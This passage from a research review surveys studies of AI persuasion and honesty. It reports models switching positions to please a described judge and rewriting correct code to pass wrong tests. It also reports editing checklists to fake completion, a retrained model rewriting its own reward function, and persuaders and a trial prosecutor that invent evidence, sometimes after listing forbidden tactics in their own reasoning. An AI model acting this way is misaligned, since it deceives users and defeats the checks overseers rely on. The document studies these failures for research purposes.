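The researchers collected 300 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. They put each question to GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash several times and in different wordings. They treated a consistent answer as the model's prior belief and dropped every question on which any model was inconsistent, which left 145. They admit that this is a relatively weak test of belief.

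Next, they told each model that its goal was to convince a judge and let it choose a side. They wrote the judge's description to conflict with the model's belief. A model that put duty above revenge, for instance, might face a vindictive judge who approved of vigilante justice. All four models often abandoned their earlier position when given such a description but rarely without one (p < 0.0001 in both debate and consultancy). Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini switched more often in consultancy, where they had no opponent, while the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate.

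The models then argued in three turns of about 200 words before a different judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had instructions to be objective and did not play the described character. In both debate and consultancy, all four models were more persuasive when they defended the position they had stated as their own. Switching sides to please the described judge therefore tended to make them less persuasive to the actual one. The experiment doesn't show how well switching sides would have worked on a judge who held the described views.

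Carro and colleagues see the advantage of sincere arguments as support for the 2018 claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Another explanation is that the judge already agreed with the models. Across repeated trials of the same question, the judge chose its more frequent answer 78% of the time in consultancy and about 85% in debate, whoever was arguing. The researchers think its prior beliefs played a substantial role. The judge and the debaters are language models whose developers trained them to behave well, so they probably share many moral views.

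A separate comparison of individual arguments fits this second explanation. GPT-5, which did not know what the debaters believed, rated their arguments as clearer, more relevant and better supported when they argued against their own beliefs (p < 0.0001 for each). If sincere arguments won because the models argued better for what they believed, those arguments should have been rated higher. Carro and colleagues suggest that insincerity may take more effort and produce more elaborate arguments, as it can in people, but they don't know whether this applies to AI systems.

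### What an instruction would have to rule out

Developers could add a constraint such as "do not lie" to the prompt, but this would miss much of the behaviour in these experiments. A model can rewrite a correct program to satisfy a wrong test, or switch sides and select true arguments for its new position, without making a false statement.

For feedback inside a conversation, the instruction would have to tell the model to change a low-scoring answer only if it finds an actual error. The model would also have to protect qualities that the score leaves out, such as civility in a social media post, and either someone must anticipate these or the model must notice that they are missing. Gallego (2025), in *Specification Self-Correction*, found that models exploited flaws in written rubrics in 50% to 70% of cases. He then had the model criticise its answer, rewrite the rubric to remove the flaw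 and answer again, which reduced this exploitation by over 90%. This helps when the flaw is in the written rubric, but a judge's unstated preference for certain keywords is harder to correct.

Training can also make a model more resistant to faulty feedback. When Chen and colleagues added examples with wrong tests to the training of an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model, hacking errors fell from 855 to 85. The model's performance on another benchmark dropped slightly because it became more reluctant to accept feedback in general.

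A search over prompts can delete or weaken the constraint itself. If prompts without "do not lie" win more debates, the search will keep them and build on them. The developer would have to put the constraint where the search can't edit it and penalise violations in the score. A list of forbidden tricks will probably be incomplete. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports on mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves programs by evolutionary search. AlphaEvolve's developers had given a reviewing agent a list of known reward hacks to check for when a user set up an experiment, but new ones were still common. In one, the system created its own type of list and redefined "length".

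When the prompt describes the judge, an instruction would have to let the model use that description to adapt its explanation but not to choose its conclusion. A doctor can use simpler words for a child without changing the diagnosis. A developer could also withhold the description until the model has committed to an answer, which would not rely on the model following an instruction. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, models that weren't given a description seldom left their original position. Other experiments have directly tested whether instructions to be truthful work on models that are trying to persuade.

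### Why checks during training can miss the behaviour

Developers usually test a model at the end of training by giving it many separate questions. A model that passes these tests can later drift in response to a user's ratings, an evolved prompt or a description of a judge. Its weights don't change when this happens, so comparing them before and after would not reveal the drift.

McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, measured how much testing a model in separate attempts can miss. In one task, a model could earn a high reward only by editing a checklist so that unfinished research looked complete. GPT-4o-mini never did this in 10,000 independent attempts, which suggests a true rate of at most 0.03%, so a safety test of ordinary size would almost certainly have found nothing. When the model saw its low reward, reflected on how to improve and tried again in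 the same conversation, it edited the checklist in 2% of runs. The same change raised the rate for more capable models from just above zero to as much as 97%. The task made cheating more likely by leaving no honest way to score well, and in some runs the model seemed to be trying to finish the work, although the prompt had said it was too late.

Memory can partly undo safety training in a similar way. Shao and colleagues had a coding model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, collect strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming tasks. With those strategies in its prompt, the share of harmful coding requests it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%.

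A model's scores on standard benchmarks can improve even as it becomes easier to mislead. Before Chen and colleagues added the wrong tests, their training had raised the Qwen model's score on new programming problems from 32.3% to 37.9%, but it had also raised the number of hacking errors in response to wrong tests from 229 to 855. The benchmark contained no misleading feedback, so it didn't measure the increase in these errors.

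Developers can look for such drift by testing the model together with the prompts, memory and feedback it will have in use. They can also use a judge that hasn't seen the conversation to rescore the results, as Pan and colleagues did with the essays. But users can write new prompts or accumulate new memories after release, so developers can't test every combination in advance.

Deleting the prompt or memory returns the model to its earlier behaviour, unless a developer has already trained it on what it produced in the meantime. McKee-Reid and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on highly rewarded attempts from their feedback loops. In two of three runs, the retrained model rewrote the function that calculated its own reward, even without further feedback. This never happened when the training data came from single attempts. The experiment was small and the cases were rare, but training had carried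 tactics the model found within a conversation into its weights.

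## Models tuned to change political opinions

A model can also be scored on how far it moves a person's opinion. Nobody can mark its conclusion right or wrong on a question such as whether taxes should rise, but people can check the factual claims it makes along the way. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, collected 466,769 such claims from more than 91,000 conversations in which language models tried to change people's political views.

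### How the experiments measured persuasion

The three experiments ran from December 2024 to May 2025, with 76,977 adults in the UK and 19 language models. Each person read statements that took a position on one of 707 political issues and rated their agreement from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages with a model instructed to persuade them of that position, and rated the statements again. They could stop after two turns but stayed for seven on average, or about nine minutes.

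The persuasive effect is the average final rating of people who had this conversation minus that of a control group who did not. The effect averaged 9.4 points across conditions, and 15.2 points among people who initially opposed the position.

Conversations were more persuasive than a single 200-word message, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), a smaller American study, had found no clear advantage for interaction over a generic message. A month after Hackenburg and colleagues' first experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

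### What made a model more persuasive

The researchers used the early conversations to tune models for persuasion in two ways. One method trained a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. The other used a reward model, as RLHF does, but one that predicted changes of opinion instead of approval.

1. The researchers gathered 56,283 conversations, along with each person's opinion before and after.
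2. They trained a version of GPT-4o to predict, from a conversation so far, how much the person's opinion would change.
3. At each turn of a new conversation, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies.
4. The reward model scored the replies, and the person saw only the one with the highest score.

This is best-of-N selection, so the persuading model's weights stayed the same. Nothing in the score depended on whether a reply was true.

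| Change | Gain in persuasive effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in the model's initial training | 1.59 |
| Information about the listener | 0.43 |
| Instruction to give facts and evidence, compared with "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.29 |
| Imitation of persuasive conversations, open models | 0.26 (not significant) |
| Reward model, open models | 2.32 |
| Reward model, commercial models | 0.63 |
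| GPT-4o of March 2025, compared with the version of August 2024 | 3.50 |

The largest gain in the table was between two versions of GPT-4o, which are thought to be the same size and to differ only in *post-training*, the further training a developer does after the initial stage. OpenAI did this training, not the researchers, and outsiders can't see what it changed. The newer version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which are probably much larger. Size predicted persuasiveness among open models that the researchers had tuned identically, but not reliably among commercial ones.

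The reward model raised the persuasive effect of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model from about 6 points to 9, about the same as the older GPT-4o. A model of that size can run on a laptop, so a group with little money could build a strong persuader without depending on a company that might refuse to help.

Personalisation had less effect than many people had feared. The researchers gave the model a person's initial opinion and reasons, and in later versions also details such as age, education and party. No method added more than a point. Argyle and colleagues had also found no clear gain from personalisation. But a small average effect can include a strong effect on a few people, as it did among Williams and colleagues' simulated users.

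### More claims and less accuracy

The prompt that asked for facts and evidence worked best of the eight the researchers compared. Two techniques from research on human persuasion, appealing to the listener's moral values and drawing out their views before arguing, did worse than just telling the model to be persuasive.

The researchers then counted how many checkable claims each conversation contained. Prompts that produced more claims also changed opinions more, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. The number of claims accounted for an estimated 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between experimental conditions, and 75% among commercial models. A prompt that asks for facts can also change a reply's length, tone and structure, so these figures don't prove that the claims themselves changed opinions.

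To measure accuracy, another version of GPT-4o searched the web and scored each claim from 0 to 100. Claims that scored above 50 counted as accurate, and 81% did. But several of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

- With the prompt for facts, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. For GPT-4.5, the figure fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.
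- The newer GPT-4o's share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower than the older version's.
- The reward model lowered the share by 2.2 points in open models.

When prompted to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other prompts. At 25 claims and 62% accuracy, a listener hears about 15 accurate claims and 10 inaccurate ones. At 10 claims and 78% accuracy, the listener hears about 8 accurate claims and 2 inaccurate ones. The prompt for facts therefore gives the listener more accurate claims and many more inaccurate ones, with no indication of which are which.

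The 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive moved opinions by 15.9 points on average and contained about 22 claims each, 30% of them inaccurate. The average conversation contained between five and six claims, 16% of them inaccurate.

Absolute accuracy scores are less certain than comparisons within one experiment, where the prompt for facts lowered accuracy both times. The automatic scores agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84), but all 198 messages in this check came from the older GPT-4o. GPT-4.5's accuracy also differed by more than ten points between experiments with similar prompts.

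### Whether false claims persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues' data suggest that persuasive models make more false claims because they try to produce many claims, rather than because false claims are more persuasive. A large Llama model told to use made-up information was 0.73 points less persuasive than the same model given the ordinary prompt for facts, a difference that could be due to chance. Across the other conditions, a higher number of inaccurate claims was not associated with more persuasion once the total number of claims was held constant. David Rand, who worked on the study, said "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth" in the Science News article *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

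The test with made-up information was weak, however, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. It shows little about how well a carefully invented statistic would work. It also doesn't show that models rewarded for persuasion will stay accurate. If listeners accept false claims as readily as true ones, accuracy adds nothing to the score, and the reward doesn't discourage false claims when a model runs short of good evidence.

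Training for persuasion doesn't always reduce accuracy. Imitating successful conversations raised the open models' share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points without making them measurably less persuasive. However, the method that scored each reply by its predicted effect on opinion made models more persuasive but less accurate.

### Voters in three countries

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tried to change people's preferences in real contests. Their Nature paper, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, covers four experiments, one each on the 2024 US presidential election, a 2024 Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs, and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. People exchanged three to five rounds of messages with a model that argued for one candidate or one side of the measure.

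The models shifted preferences in every setting. Rand, who also worked on this study, told Marketplace (*Candidates campaign for AI attention*, 2026) that a conversation of about six minutes before the American election had perhaps three to four times the effect of a standard political advertisement. A single advertisement usually does little, so the change is smaller than that multiple makes it sound. If an advertisement shifted preferences by one point, the conversation would shift them by three or four. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later, close to the figure from the British experiments.

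The conversations again persuaded mainly through facts and evidence, but models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. According to Nature Asia (2025), the political scientists Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai argue in a commentary that persuasion by AI can exploit imbalances in what models "know". Two campaigns could therefore give the same model equivalent instructions, and one side's voters would still get less accurate information. A developer who measured only average accuracy would miss this difference.

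### Debaters and canvassers against AI

In June 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute released *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study comparing AI with people who persuade competitively or professionally. The study analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, the conversations were about ten British policy questions, while the control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

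| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on opinions, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen crowd workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in an earlier persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. After the coaching, they made more claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only about one point, which could be due to chance.

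The AI lost its lead when the researchers limited the length and speed of its messages. The unrestricted models wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. With similar lengths and delays, the AI made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, leaving it level with the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6). Because length and speed changed together, it is unclear which mattered more. The rules also prevented people from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply, so a canvassing firm free of those rules might close part of the gap with unrestricted AI.

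The accuracy results resemble those of 2025. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion and with people feeling they had learned a lot. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people thought the persuader had lied or made things up.

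The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Each person received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence. Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what a donation achieves in practice, increased it by 21.3 pence. Claude persuaded more people to give, and those who gave donated more. Giving away some of a £1 bonus is a real but easy choice, so the result may not carry over to a monthly direct debit.

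Most of these effects faded. In September 2026, the researchers again asked 2,782 people from the first three experiments for their opinions, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. When people in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

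### Why so little of this is visible outside experiments

Any campaign or intelligence agency can now use a model that outperforms champion debaters in text. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if this ability worked in ordinary life, its effects should be visible by now, but finds "no evidence of AI persuasion in the wild". In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) reached a similar but more cautious conclusion in October and stressed how hard it is to know what current systems can do.

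A lack of evidence is a weaker reason to doubt influence that people try to hide. The 2026 study cites reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to help them hold text conversations. Outsiders can't randomly assign voters to such an operation, so even a successful one might leave no measurable trace. But two differences between experiments and ordinary life are better reasons to expect smaller effects.

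The first difficulty is attention. Hackenburg and colleagues paid the people being persuaded about £12 an hour in 2026, and their conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and says that getting someone's attention is difficult. If a campaign messages 100,000 voters, and 1,000 of them hold a full conversation and move by 10 points each, the average across the list moves by 0.1 points. Simon also cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and others that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 by traditional methods. That would save a campaign about a quarter to a half, although generating the text is almost free.

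The second is consent, because participants in the voter experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them and had agreed to take part. A campaign that announces the same aim gives people a reason to leave the conversation, but one that hides it has to wait for the subject to come up or raise it without arousing suspicion.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested hidden persuasion on 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The secret arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved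 them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. The result is the best evidence for the sceptics, since it measures what happened over weeks of use, but it may not mean that people resisted the arguments. If the subject came up for only one user in ten, and the chatbot then persuaded that user as much as an open conversation would, the average would be 0.036, almost exactly what Kalla found. People who talk about politics with a chatbot every day could be much more exposed than the average user. With three groups of about a thousand people, chance alone could easily produce a one-point shift, though a shift of that size would matter in a close election if it were real and reached everyone.

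Voters also ask chatbots political questions on their own, so campaigns don't have to get their attention first. Marketplace reports that candidates have begun trying to influence the answers. One candidate for a transport board in the Denver area found that chatbots had no information about his race, so he arranged profiles for himself and his opponents on the election website Ballotpedia. This gave the chatbots more information, but a campaign could supply selective information in the same way. The chatbot would then repeat one side's case even if it hadn't been trained to persuade.

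### Evidence that arrives faster than anyone can check it

Kalla's secret chatbot barely changed opinions, yet it is the clearest violation of autonomy in these experiments. Its users did not know it was trying to influence them, which makes it manipulative under Susser and colleagues' definition. The open conversation, which did not hide its aim, was about ten times as effective. Whether it respected listeners' reasoning depends on how the facts changed their opinions.

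There is a good case that a model tuned to change political opinions can respect people's autonomy. If it offers sound evidence, it is using what El-Sayed and colleagues call rational persuasion, and the listener can question it, disagree or leave. Hackenburg and colleagues note that information-rich persuasion might leave citizens better informed, if the information is accurate and people can absorb it. Much ordinary political advocacy is also selective or misleading, so the fair comparison is between the model and what people would otherwise have heard.

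The models make claims so quickly that, in practice, listeners have to take nearly all of them on trust. The unrestricted models in 2026 made 37 claims in conversations that lasted about 14 minutes, or one every 23 seconds. Someone who spent two minutes looking up each claim would need about an hour and a quarter.

People can trust a speaker and remain autonomous, as patients do with their doctors. A patient has grounds for trust because the doctor's job is to be right. A reward model that predicts changes of opinion, by contrast, selects replies only for their effect, and a listener who knew this would want to discount the evidence in them. Telling listeners that they are talking to an AI doesn't tell them that its replies were selected this way.

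Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why more claims persuade more people, but their data can't distinguish between them. Each claim may persuade the listener a little more. A long list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener. Or people may treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing them. In the first two cases, the listener is responding to the content, and the main risk is that the content is false. In the third, the listener is responding to the quantity of evidence instead of judging it, which would be a form of manipulation even if every claim were true.

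Listeners' impressions are little help in telling these cases apart. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) describes a manipulated person as someone who feels "played" on looking back, but people can only feel this if they find out what happened. In the 2026 experiments, listeners' suspicions of lying were almost unrelated to how much was false. Checking every claim would not be enough either, because "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission", as Rand says in a press release reposted by The Good Men Project.

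A limit on length and speed would give listeners more time to think. It would also give them less information, since people felt they had learned less from the slowed-down AI and rated its arguments as weaker. Like the word limit on Kenton and colleagues' critic, it restrains the persuader without making its claims more accurate. A slower model could still choose its 12 claims for their persuasive effect, but listeners would have a better chance of checking the important ones.

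## Instructing persuasive models to be truthful

The political persuaders tended to become less accurate as they became more convincing. An obvious remedy is to tell the model to use only true information. In one large experiment, this instruction cut a model's ability to promote conspiracy theories by more than half. In another, models trained to win over customers, voters and social media users often made more unsupported claims, even though every prompt included an instruction to stick to the facts.

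### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Only those who answered between 25 and 75 continued. They then talked, typically for five to ten minutes, to a model that argued either for or against the theory, and rated their confidence again. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so a model arguing for a theory was nearly always arguing for something false.

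In three of the experiments, the prompt allowed the model to invent evidence. The third row of the table shows the exception.

| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when it argued for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, accurate claims only | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
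| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

GPT-4o tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations, with or without OpenAI's safeguards. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after standard GPT-4o supplied invented evidence.

In the first experiment, participants' trust in AI rose more after a conversation promoting the theory (0.52 points on a seven-point scale) than after one debunking it (0.37 points, p = 0.028). People also found the promoter's arguments stronger, more informative and less adversarial. Costello and colleagues suggest that the promoter had an advantage because it agreed with something people already half believed. The difference in trust was weaker in the second experiment (p = 0.078), and the debunker received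 higher ratings in an analysis that pools all four experiments. Costello and colleagues do not explain this conflict. If the first result is right, training on user approval would have favoured the model that misled people.

### What "no consistent truth advantage" means

When GPT-4o was free to invent evidence, it moved people about as far towards a theory as away from it. With its safeguards removed, it moved people 1.5 points further when promoting a theory than when debunking one (95% interval −1.0 to 4.0). Among the newer models, Claude was better at promoting theories and Gemini at debunking them. Costello and colleagues therefore found no consistent truth advantage. If a system is rewarded for the size of the change in belief, arguing for the truth adds little or nothing to its reward, so *t* − *f* is close to zero.

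The finding concerns the position a model defends, not each claim it makes. Most of GPT-4o's claims were accurate even when it was promoting a theory. The finding is also about averages. In the first experiment, debunking moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, while promotion moved 7% that far. Part of that gap may come from the scale, because the average starting belief was 55 and more people had room to fall by 40 points than to rise by 40.

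Truth had a clearer advantage in what people were willing to post. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to post it. After debunking, the share of people willing to post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22. Promotion by Claude and by Grok each raised the share willing to post in favour by about nine points, but neither increase was statistically significant. People may be more careful about what they say publicly than about what they believe.

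Corrections also worked. In the first experiment, a correction lowered belief by 19 points, to almost six points below where it had started. However, the conditions were ideal. Participants first read that the AI had probably misled them. They then talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which had access to the whole earlier conversation and the persuader's instructions, and which rebutted each false claim. Outside an experiment, someone trying to correct a false belief rarely has the transcript and may never reach the person who holds it.

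Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that arguing for the truth gave a similarly limited advantage on questions about science, logic and probability that have definite answers. Participants answered 30 questions and then discussed five of them with an adviser. An adviser arguing for the right answer was more persuasive than one arguing for a wrong answer only when participants were already very confident in their own answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a model that was always right persuaded them 67% of the time and one that was always wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which Jones and colleagues treat as equally persuasive.

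### What the instruction changed

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues removed GPT-4o's permission to invent evidence and told it to always use accurate and truthful arguments. The share of false claims in conversations promoting a theory fell from 23% to 6%. Their effect on belief fell from 11.9 points to 4.6, while debunking worked about as well as before.

Some of this drop came from refusals. In 14.8% of the conversations, the model did not argue for the theory as instructed. It often began presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by an average of 14.4 points in these conversations. For the overall change to be +4.6, the remaining conversations must have raised belief by an average of nearly eight points. By this rough calculation, refusals account for a little over three points of the drop and weaker persuasion for about four. Costello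 and colleagues attribute more of the drop to refusals.

The comparison cannot separate the effect of banning invention from that of demanding accuracy, because the prompt changed in both ways at once. The researchers also recruited the two groups separately, with average ages of 59 and 48, and did not preregister the third experiment. Differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the result, though, because they would have had to weaken promotion without affecting debunking.

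The instruction did not stop the model from misleading people with true statements. A model can, for example, list real coincidences that look suspicious and leave out the ordinary explanation. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, promotion raised belief by about five points in the third experiment and by more than ten in the first two.

An instruction to be truthful also protects people only if whoever writes the prompt chooses to include it. Developers can build some resistance into the model itself, as the results for GPT-5.2, one of the four models in the last experiment, show. Its prompt permitted it to invent evidence, but it tried to promote the theory in only 21% of conversations. It argued against the theory in 63% and refused in 16%. On average, people assigned to hear it promote a theory believed that theory 14 points less afterward. Claude, Gemini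 and Grok followed the same prompt in 88% to 97% of conversations, so this resistance was not standard among leading models.

GPT-4o's response to the instruction may not carry over to other subjects. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) told models to write honest product listings while competing with other sellers. The models still invented product features in 63% to 80% of listings, even though they had not been trained to win. One likely reason is that they saw only some of a product's features and could see what their rivals were advertising, whereas GPT-4o already knew a great deal about the moon landing.

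### Training models to win customers, voters and likes

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models for competitive success while telling them to be truthful. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. The social media prompt asked for a post that would get the most likes "while staying faithful to the facts", and the other two prompts contained similar instructions.

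Training had three steps.

1. The model wrote two versions of a message, each preceded by its reasoning.
2. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, compared the versions, commented on them and chose one.
3. The model learned to imitate the version that most of them preferred, along with the reasoning behind it.

This method is called *rejection fine-tuning*. In a second method, *text feedback*, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments, which might indicate what had made a message work. El and Zou trained two small models, a Qwen and a Llama, each with eight billion parameters. The table shows the results of text feedback for messages about new products, candidates and events. A gain of five points means the trained model won 55% of contests against its original version.

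| Task | Model | Gain in win rate, in points | Problem measured | Share of messages, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% |
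| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% → 5.5% |

In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as made of soft silicone, a material the product description never mentioned. In a post about a bombing, it changed "at least 78" deaths to 80.

El and Zou emphasise relative increases. For example, they report a rise in disinformation on social media from 1.7% to 4.8% as a 188.6% increase. They also pair some gains with harms from different training runs. Their summary lists a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, but the gain came from Llama with text feedback and the increase in disinformation came from Qwen with rejection fine-tuning.

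The absolute changes are mostly small. Each percentage describes 1,024 messages, so Llama's increase in sales misrepresentation amounts to about three extra pitches. If the messages are treated as independent, only the two social media changes are larger than chance would easily produce, and one of them is an improvement. The case for a general effect rests more on the fact that nine of the ten comparisons between a model's original and trained versions point towards more harm under at least one of the two training methods. These comparisons cover five kinds of problem, including populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour.

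The results were less consistent when El and Zou changed the simulated audience. The people in the original audience had short biographies, some taken from film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. With an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and place of residence, misrepresentation and populist rhetoric still rose on average. Election disinformation did not, and social media disinformation rose in only one of four training runs.

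GPT-4o checked the messages and flagged as disinformation only numbers or quantitative claims that were missing from the source. This test would flag a correct figure that the model writing the message had learned in training, and would miss a false accusation that contained no number. Human checkers mostly agreed with GPT-4o on ten flagged and ten unflagged messages for each kind of problem. But ten unflagged messages are too few to rule out an error rate of a few per cent, which is about the size of the rates El and Zou were measuring.

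Real people preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 choices (56%). This confirms that the model had become more persuasive, but it doesn't show that the dishonest descriptions were the ones they chose.

### Why training can wear down an instruction

Unlike Costello's instruction, which applied to a model that stayed the same, El and Zou's had to keep working while the model learned from its successes. Every competing message came from the same prompt, so the instruction to be truthful gave none of them an advantage. The audience alone decided which messages won, and it could not see the product description.

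Suppose a share *p* of a model's messages contains an invention, and such a message beats an honest one with probability *w*. If the model writes messages in pairs and learns to imitate the winners exactly, the share after one round is

p² + 2p(1 − p)·w

If *w* is 0.5, the share stays at *p*. If *w* is 0.6 and the share starts at 6%, it rises to 7% after one round and 22% after eight. An instruction that cut the share from 22% to 6% would therefore delay the problem by eight rounds. Preventing it requires lowering *w* to 0.5 or below.

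Because there is no truth advantage, the audience can't be relied on to push *w* below 0.5. Invented claims can also spread without being individually more persuasive, if listeners respond to the number of claims, as they seemed to in the political experiments.

The same mechanism can improve honesty when honest answers win, as when Kenton and colleagues' solver learned to ignore an instruction to mislead.

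El and Zou trained their models on the winning messages in only one pass, which may be why the changes were small. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested training towards either business success or honesty. Fifty steps of reinforcement learning were not enough to produce a clear change, and the rate of deception moved by two percentage points in each direction.

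### A prosecutor trained to get convictions

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which longer training had a much larger effect. The experiment used criminal trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. A Qwen model played the prosecutor and was given a list of the evidence and the instruction "Be honest about what you present." A larger Qwen model played the judge, who couldn't see the list. After three speeches, the prosecutor's reward was the increase in the judge's probability of conviction, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

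Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor had to report his results truthfully, but the model playing the prosecutor here could lie, and it learned to do so during training. Before training, the smaller of the two main models raised a sceptical judge's probability of conviction from 10% to 59%. After 100 training steps, that probability reached 96%, and the number of invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The trained models also invented more claims when selling houses and giving nutrition advice, tasks that were not part of their training.

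Wei and colleagues then tried a far more detailed instruction that defined 31 permitted strategies and 11 forbidden ones, such as false information, threats and pretending to have official authority. At first this reduced the number of forbidden strategies per trial by 6% in the smaller model and 14% in the larger one. Fine-tuning the models on honest speeches beforehand reduced the number further. But both benefits faded once the models began training to win convictions. In some transcripts, the prosecutor correctly listed the forbidden strategies in its written reasoning, then used them in its speech.

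The models may have invented some claims by mistake. When Wei and colleagues asked a prosecutor model whether the claims it had invented were true, later versions of the model wrongly accepted more of them than earlier versions did. An instruction not to invent evidence is of limited use to a model that can't tell which evidence it invented. Yet when the researchers trained the models to recognise invented claims almost perfectly, the number of forbidden strategies hardly changed. The models still received more reward for making false claims, even when they could recognise them.

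### Making falsehood cost something

Wei and colleagues had more success when they changed the reward. They subtracted 0.3 for each forbidden strategy that another model detected in the prosecutor's speeches. Leaving out the formatting bonus, the reward became

R = increase in probability of conviction − 0.3 × number of forbidden strategies

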